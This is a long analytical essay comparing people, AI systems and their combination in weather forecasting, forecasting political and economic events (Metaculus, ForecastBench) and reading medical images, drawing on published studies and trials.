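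Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official Atlantic storm track forecasts changed less from one update to the next than those of the leading individual models and the two automated blends they compared. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit. But a program could also make its forecasts steadier by averaging a model's last few runs or limiting how far the track may move at each update. The programs in the comparison were built mainly for accuracy, so it is unknown whether people would still balance accuracy and steadiness better than a program designed to do both.

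Another reason is that specialists have to decide how far to trust a new model. At the start of 2025, they could not know that DeepMind's model would do so well. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that, about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, the model gave them unusual confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly. They followed the model and were right. The GFS wrongly predicted that Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

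Four months later, only the GFS consistently predicted a huge snowstorm for New York, while the machine-learned models were less certain. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that many forecasters held back from predicting one, partly because of the GFS's past performance. The storm became the city's biggest in a decade. Relying on a model's record is sensible on average, but here it led people away from the right forecast. Two storms are weak evidence, but the second gives some reason to doubt that human judgement is especially valuable in extreme weather.

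Forecasters also correct known faults in a model, and this work can disappear quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a machine-learned model that predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but badly underestimated wind speeds, which a specialist could allow for. In August 2026 the Centre introduced an automatic correction for the main run, which cut the error to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms. It has not yet applied the correction to the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

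### What weather services now ask of forecasters

The National Weather Service wants its forecasters to spend less time producing forecasts. *Post-Processing of the National Blend of Models* (Rudack and Manikin, 2024) describes the Blend as a way to give them more time to explain hazards and their uncertainty to the public and to partners such as emergency services. The Service's parent agency, NOAA, presents the Blend in *National Blend of Models* as a starting point for the official forecast, so forecasters can still change it, and they may need to in severe weather. *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events* (Sims, Young and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Blend does well over long periods but may not be the best guidance for a particular event.

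At the Hurricane Center, specialists still choose and blend models for each storm. Dan Brown, who heads operations there, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and that the specialist was becoming more important than ever (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times). He has an obvious interest in that view, and the recent track scores do not support it as a claim about accuracy. It could still be true of the rest of the job, such as explaining to a mayor who is considering an evacuation what a forecast means for the town's roads and hospitals, and how likely it is to change.

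None of the verification records measures how much this advice helps. Novak and colleagues left it out of their study, along with the cost of employing forecasters. Hurricane forecast scores do not isolate a specialist's contribution either, because they compare the finished forecast with each model, not with what a program would have issued using all the guidance the specialist had. In *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026), the National Weather Service announced public scores for its own machine-learned models, but these compare the models with the observed weather, not with the agency's forecasters.

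A forecaster who leaves the Blend alone on most days and steps in for a dangerous storm is much like Snellman's athlete who never practises. Novak and colleagues took the risk of lost skill seriously but thought that training forecasters and scoring their forecasts promptly could reduce it. Managers at their centre had encouraged forecasters to start from the best guidance and change it only when confident, and the forecasters' lead over the European model in predicting rain nearly doubled in five years. That was before the Blend, and no published measurement shows whether forecasters have since become better or worse at knowing when to overrule the guidance.

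## Forecasting political and economic events

Whether a government will fall or a central bank will cut interest rates is harder to reduce to a formula than the weather, which can be modeled with equations and decades of daily measurements. People made nearly all such political and economic forecasts until language models could read the news. The best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of machines in the middle of 2025, but a year later the two were about level. The algebra of combining forecasts suggests that a hybrid should be most useful when people and machines are about equally accurate, because each is good enough to correct the other.

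### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of estimating the probability of future events. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting contests among thousands of volunteers in the early 2010s and selected roughly the best 2 per cent. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

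The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate. Her score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the bank cuts the rate and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

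A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 80 per cent, giving that number yields an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Claiming to be certain or lowering her forecast to 60 per cent would each raise the expected score to 0.20.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared forecasting bots with professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom it picks for their record on the site. Companies, hobbyists and Metaculus itself supply the bots. Most bots search the news and then use one or more language models to estimate a probability.

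In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that a bot could not make the team by being lucky on the 99 shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

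The head-to-head score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. If the Pros gave an event 80 per cent, the bots gave it 70 per cent and it happened, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score into a ratio of probabilities.

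| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 99.7% |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval beside it is derived from his p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 93 per cent of the time, so the result gives no reason to think that the Pros were better. The interval also includes leads of several points for either team, so the result doesn't establish that they were equal.

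Individual Pros look stronger than their team does, but some of their lead over the bots may come from having colleagues. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four still did. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each could draw on the views of nine colleagues, while the bots worked separately. In spring, teams of two to ten bots outscored the best single bot, with around −2 or slightly better against the Pro team, compared with −4.51.

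Adding bots to a team improved its score only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, because the weak bots pulled the median forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots can both enter the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, a bot won for the first time. Other bots finished second and fifth, and people finished third and fourth.

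Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four start-ups that had together raised more than 15 million dollars. His win suggests that matching good human forecasters doesn't require a well-funded laboratory, though luck may play a large part in a contest of about fifty questions.

Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The questions also resolved within about four months. The Cup's scoring may favour bots too, because entrants score highest by staying closest to the truth for longest. A program can update every forecast whenever there is news, but a person with a job will let some go out of date.

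Simple bots have done less well. Metaculus entered a bot of its own in each of three earlier Cups, and they finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd. Compared with people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bots ranked in the middle or lower.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

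Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from public forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions in July.

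The superforecasters and the AI systems have answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that 39 superforecasters made one set of predictions on 21 July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering new questions since. To allow for differences in difficulty, the Institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, giving the superforecasters an advantage of 0.0173. Cassi's advantage, on later questions, was 0.0220. Parity on market questions therefore means that each beat the market by a similar margin, two years apart.

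In the overall comparison, a test of whether Cassi was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. This is weak evidence that those two companies' systems equal the superforecasters, because a slightly less accurate system could easily produce the same values. The Institute itself says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

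### An old baseline and a visible price

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research project, sells superforecasters' predictions. Later that month, its *Not So Fast* objected that the Institute was comparing improving machines with a human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal work. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, teams had consistently beaten individuals.

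These are fair objections to the claim about superforecasters at their best. They are much weaker against the broader claim that machines have caught up with expert forecasters, because Metaculus's Pros made new forecasts each season and could talk to each other, and the bots still roughly matched them. Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date, and had quoted it as saying that the Pros led "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September. But neither contest lets people revise their forecasts over months, so Good Judgment's point about updating still stands.

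Its other main objection is that a system could score well by copying the crowd's opinion from market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus used 423,396 forecasts to test whether AI systems improve on the market price they are shown. ForecastBench scores forecasts on a scale where always answering 50 per cent gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. On market questions, submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93. Three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better, and most made a good human forecast worse.

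Cassi's score of 76.6 is too high to be explained by copying the market price. Even the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent, would have scored only 72.26. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen the prices, and one of them noted that the market's 36 per cent seemed about right. But Dominus tested 527 entries, and after he corrected for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi and the superforecasters demonstrably beat it only if they are tested separately. Dominus defends doing so because other people had singled them out beforehand.

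The Institute had conceded several of these points when it announced the result. It wrote that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time and that further outcomes could change the ranking, and it promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. It told Dominus that it measures the systems against the price on the due date because the systems have tools to find current information. This makes the test stricter for a system that relies on the older price. Good Judgment has already objected that if the new round is run like the last, its predictions will become outdated in the same way.

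Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but on that one question a forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of only 0.0064, compared with 0 for certainty. A forecaster who was certain and wrong would score 1. Telling insight from overconfidence takes many such decisions, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year.

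Good Judgment goes further, arguing that an AI anchored to the market cannot avoid the market's overreactions. This is true of a system that follows prices, but developers can build one that doesn't. The start-up FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from market prices, and its 100,000-dollar portfolio gained 6 per cent between June and September 2026. A few months of profit could be luck, but the system was clearly not just repeating the price.

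### Pooling people and machines

The AIA Forecaster, a language-model system described in a 2025 technical report, was less accurate than the prices in active prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. If one counts a market price as the opinion of the people betting, this is synergy between people and machine. Under Bates and Granger's rule, the system's errors must have differed enough from the market's for its forecasts to receive some weight in the combination.

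ForecastBench contains a less encouraging test of the same pairing. The Institute ran its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that they typically scored 51.5 without it, little better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The models lost accuracy by overruling a more accurate crowd, much as the people who read hotel reviews did by overruling a more accurate machine. The result may again differ from the AIA Forecaster's because of who made the final decision.

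Metaculus's figures imply that averaging the Pros' and bots' probabilities on every question in spring 2026 would have scored no better than the Pros alone. The Pros scored 0 and the bots −1.25, so the midpoint of their scores was about −0.6. An average of two forecasts scores at least as well as the midpoint, and the gain over it grows as the forecasts differ more. With a logarithmic score, the gain is at most an eighth of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two teams' probabilities. The published interval implies a typical difference of about 0.18, so the gain was at most 0.18²/8, or 0.004, which is 0.4 points on Metaculus's scale. The average would therefore have scored −0.2 at best.

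The summer figures allow for a larger gain from averaging. If there were again about 100 shared questions, the typical difference was about 0.32, and a plain average could have beaten both teams by up to about 1 point. A gain of 1 point would mean putting 1 per cent more probability on what happened, such as 80.8 per cent instead of 80. Byun and Wilder found a very high error correlation on ForecastBench questions, which is doubtful but would also leave little to gain from averaging.

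Dividing the questions between the bots and the Pros might do slightly better. In spring, the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost on the other types. Giving the bots the numerical questions and the Pros the rest would have raised the Pros' overall score by a little under 1 point. But this rule is based on the same results it is supposed to predict, and it would have done badly in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots lost by 23.2 points on numerical questions.

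A bot can also get a second opinion within minutes from another model instead of a human forecaster. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament, included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models. The program takes the median of all the models' forecasts.

### Do professionals forecast better with AI?

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* sums up the company's position as "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other," but gives no measurements of superforecasters working with AI. Its evidence is that superforecasters still led the benchmark in early 2026. That was a reason to keep them, but it did not show that adding AI improved their forecasts. In July the company added that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledged that the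 sample was small. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an obvious reason to prefer an answer that includes human forecasters.

Those who think people are becoming unnecessary often have a commercial interest in that view too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen. A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now asks how much human supervision they still need. He used to think machines would lack the judgement people gain from experience, but now believes forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. Diligent people also used to gain an advantage over machines by finding the kinds of facts that Preseen's program now finds. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's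 documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

Telling the Future reports that top forecasters generally use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's system as another professional helping him improve his predictions. Some of Metaculus's Pros may therefore have used AI too, in which case the near tie was between human-machine hybrids and machines alone. That would suggest that the person's contribution had become small, at least on short-term questions.

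One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. His case shows what a person using AI can achieve, but the press covered him because his return was one of the largest in Kalshi's history. His winnings also don't show how well he or the tools would have done alone.

No 2026 trial appears to have compared professional forecasters who see an AI's forecast, the same forecasters without it, and the AI alone on the same questions. Csaszar and colleagues, for example, only pooled forecasts afterwards. Good Judgment's claim could therefore be right, but the strongest measured evidence for combining people and AI comes from the AIA Forecaster, and that combination used a market price, which takes almost no effort to look up.

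A forecast from superforecasters costs more than 10,000 dollars and takes up to a week, according to Hindustan Times, whereas one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If adding superforecasters really raised the probability given to the actual outcome by 1 per cent, an investor who divided a fund between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the forecast probabilities would get back 1 per cent more money per question. On a fund of a million dollars, that is 10,000 dollars, or roughly the fee. A government deciding whether to prepare for a war might pay that much for a smaller improvement, but most users of forecasts have less at stake.

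The market price may not reflect human opinion for much longer. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI use is surging on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, and Preseen's other founder expects AI systems to dominate both markets soon. Combining a machine's forecast with the price would then largely mean combining it with other machines' forecasts.

### Questions on which people may still be ahead

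Most of these contests ask whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they act, such as how cutting a police budget would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but improving gradually. The Institute is preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

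Riviere thinks people also keep an advantage on questions about events years away, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. These questions will probably be among the last on which anyone can show that human input no longer helps, because the answers take so long to arrive.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expects people to remain useful where data is sparse and circumstances are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". But human forecasters also learn from the past, and systems that search the news can pick up a change the day it happens. A better reason to keep people involved is that they can gather unpublished information, such as what an official says over dinner. Like the loan officer, they could then pass it to the machine without making the forecast themselves.

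Good Judgment also values the work of choosing which questions to ask. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says advanced systems can now write their own questions. Accuracy scores do not measure whether those questions are as useful to a minister or a company as the ones a good adviser would ask.

### What people had predicted about parity

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. Five months later, the Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Parity falls short of the clear win the survey asked about, but even the most optimistic group had probably expected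 the gap to close more slowly. Many respondents had warned that an early win might reflect the benchmark's design more than forecasting skill.

That same month, Metaculus (2026) projected from current trends that AI would pass its general community by April 2026 and the Pros by the middle of 2027. The bots had nearly matched the Pros by the spring tournament, which was already under way when the projection came out. The two measure slightly different things, since the projection used a leaderboard of models that were all given one standard prompt, while the head-to-head series uses the ten best bots. The bots have not passed the Pros yet, so the mid-2027 date could still prove right.

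ForecastBench's published scale also makes it hard to tell how fast AI is gaining on the superforecasters. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the way the scale adjusts as the pool of questions gets harder. The leading AI entry's score rose from 75.8 to 76.6 over the same months, which understates how much it gained on the superforecasters.

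Extrapolating Metaculus's results in 2025 would have underestimated the bots. A straight line through the first four seasons shows them falling another 3.5 points behind human forecasters each quarter, reaching about −30 in early 2026, when they actually scored −1.25. The intervals were so wide that the downward trend may never have existed. By the next comparison, developers had newer models and had become better at building programs around them, and most of a 20-point gap had closed in nine months.

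## Reading medical images

AI caught up with expert forecasters sooner than most of them had expected, but the best-known prediction about radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets X-rays and other scans, was too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' work better than they did within five years, or ten at most.

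Radiologists have prospered since. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their average salary at 571,000 dollars in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years. Even so, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute projects a shortage through 2055, according to Natoe AI (2026), which sells AI-assisted readings and so has a reason to stress the shortage.

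Hinton's career advice was therefore poor, but his claim about reading images was less wrong than it seems from the job market. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, separates the prediction from the advice. Machines can overtake radiologists at reading images while hospitals keep hiring them. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

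### Radiologists who see a machine's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well radiologists work with AI. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI system's prediction, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Most saw each patient only once, but 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four versions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 others read 50 patients' X-rays first without the prediction and then with it. These repeat readings let the researchers see how much a radiologist changed her mind about the same patient. The researchers first released the study in 2023 and have since revised it.

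The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and was given only the image. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Few such findings have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one with the abnormality 85 per cent of the time. A formula that optimally combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgement would have done so 88 per cent of the time, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's prediction did not capture.

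Yet seeing the prediction did not make them more accurate on average, although their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's. They also took about 4 per cent longer over each patient. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The clinical history, however, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing gain to two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 on a scale where 1 means taking it at face value. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of a cloudy patch, and the AI's prediction, taken at face value, should raise this to 90 per cent. At a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate only to about 64 per cent.

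The other mistake was correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. If 20 per cent of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 40 per cent chance of having it, the prediction alone is a reason for suspicion. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow and put the chance at 70 per cent, the AI's lower estimate from the same image should make her less suspicious. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

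In 23 per cent of readings, correlation neglect pushed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the prediction widened the gap between her estimate and the specialists' verdict by 4.2 percentage points. In 25 per cent, the prediction pushed her in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and the gap narrowed by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52 per cent, where she could overshoot, it widened by 3.2 points. These effects almost cancel out. The published estimates imply that ideal use of the prediction would have narrowed the average gap by nearly 8 points, or about a third. Some of that gain probably comes from correcting radiologists' habitual over- and underestimates, which would not require an AI system.

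The researchers then used the AI's prediction to work out who should decide each case, counting a radiologist's time at 10 dollars per patient. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than 100 dollars. As that cost rises, people should decide more cases, up to about 51 per cent, mostly without seeing the prediction. When the AI gave a probability near zero, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. For mid-range probabilities, radiologists did better than the AI, and showing them the prediction made them worse. The most accurate division saved 4.90 dollars per patient compared with having a radiologist read every case.

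Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly handle cases separately. This advice depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes when they combine the AI's prediction with other evidence. If they combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction in far more cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later experiment on fact-checking that led to a slightly different rule, in which people handle the uncertain cases and see the AI's prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the other cases.

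The radiologists' advantage in the first experiment may also be temporary. CheXpert lacked the clinical history because of privacy rules and the work of anonymizing notes. Only the radiologists had this history because nobody had given it to the machine, and much of it is already in hospital computers. The experiment also used an AI system from 2019 and gave radiologists little practice with it beyond 50 examples.

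Radiologists change their behaviour as they use a system for longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

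The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it. Agreement rates do not show which happened, and mortality is an insensitive measure because a few more missed clots would barely affect it. Some radiologists still rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But the vast majority of screened women are healthy, and breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in south-west Sweden, tested whether AI could pick out the images that need a second reader.

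Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, one radiologist read each examination that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10. In earlier studies of past images, the highest-scoring tenth of examinations had contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening found. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the software's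 marks on suspicious spots. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent for further tests, unless the software was obviously wrong.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the number of readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

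| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

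Radiologists in the AI group made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, without significantly more false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance that the method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the method narrowly passed. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less frequent in the AI group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the outcome as "fewer missed cancer cases".

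The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, yet the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Chance aside, most of the extra cancers must be ones that the next routine screening would have found anyway or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind earlier may help a woman, but finding the second exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises the sensitivity figure. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, which makes it less likely that most were harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help separate the two kinds.

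MASAI used deferral only for the second reading. The machine decided alone that about nine women in ten did not need a second radiologist, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The first reading was shared, because the radiologist saw the machine's score and sometimes its marks.

The deferral saved labour, but it probably does not directly explain the extra cancers found, because no group of images routinely got more readers than in the control group. Putting the riskiest images in a separate list may have kept radiologists more alert, but it is more likely that the scores and marks helped them find more cancers. MASAI is therefore also evidence that shared reading can work, contrary to what Agarwal and colleagues found for chest X-rays.

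Several differences could explain the conflict. Transpara was a commercial product for one narrow task, and biopsies confirmed the cancers, whereas the chest study relied on expert opinion. The Swedish radiologists also had less freedom to ignore the machine. They were told to recall the women it ranked in the top 1 per cent unless they saw an obvious reason not to. That group included about 530 women, nearly half as many as the radiologists recalled in total.

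The trial did not test Transpara by itself, so it could show augmentation but not synergy. ScienceBlog reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have nevertheless started using AI, largely because they are short of staff.

### Readings with no radiologist

In another Swedish study, Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each did about as well in breast screening as two radiologists. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI also reduced false alarms. Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. If AI alone is as accurate as AI with a radiologist, the radiologist adds no accuracy on these images, although there could be small differences in either direction.

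Regulators have allowed some machines to work alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a tool that detects diabetic eye disease. In 2022 Oxipit's ChestLink, a program for chest X-rays, was cleared in the European Union. The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* explains that ChestLink reports by itself only on X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. It passes all others to a radiologist. In Britain, behold.ai obtained clearance for a similar product in 2020, but regulators still required a radiologist to review its decisions.

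A program that clears only the normal images and leaves the rest to radiologists is deferring in a fuller sense than in MASAI. This fits what Agarwal and colleagues recommend, because machines in their study were most useful when they gave a very low probability of disease. The mistake that matters is then a missed abnormality, because no radiologist looks at the image, while a false alarm only means that a radiologist spends a few minutes on a healthy patient.

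Oxipit says that ChestLink made no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilot programmes. This is the company's own count, and its value depends on how many images the pilots included. Even 1,000 reports without an error would be compatible with a true rate of 3 errors per 1,000. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous AI was not ready, because programs often did worse on patients from places other than where they were built. Their members' jobs were at stake, but the objection is serious, and Oxipit itself recommends a period of supervised use at each new site.

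By the end of 2025, radiology accounted for 1,094 of the FDA's 1,430 authorisations of AI medical devices, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). That total doesn't measure how many hospitals use the devices, and most such tools support a doctor instead of replacing one. New products are taking over more of the radiologist's work while leaving her the final decision. In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. This status speeds up review but does not permit sale, and a clinician would still have to approve each report. Natoe AI's radiologists also sign every report its software drafts. A radiologist who edits a finished draft may be as tempted to pass it on unchanged as the weather forecasters who start from automated guidance.

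### What happens when the machine is switched off

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The clearest sign comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

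Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these examinations before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4 per cent). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

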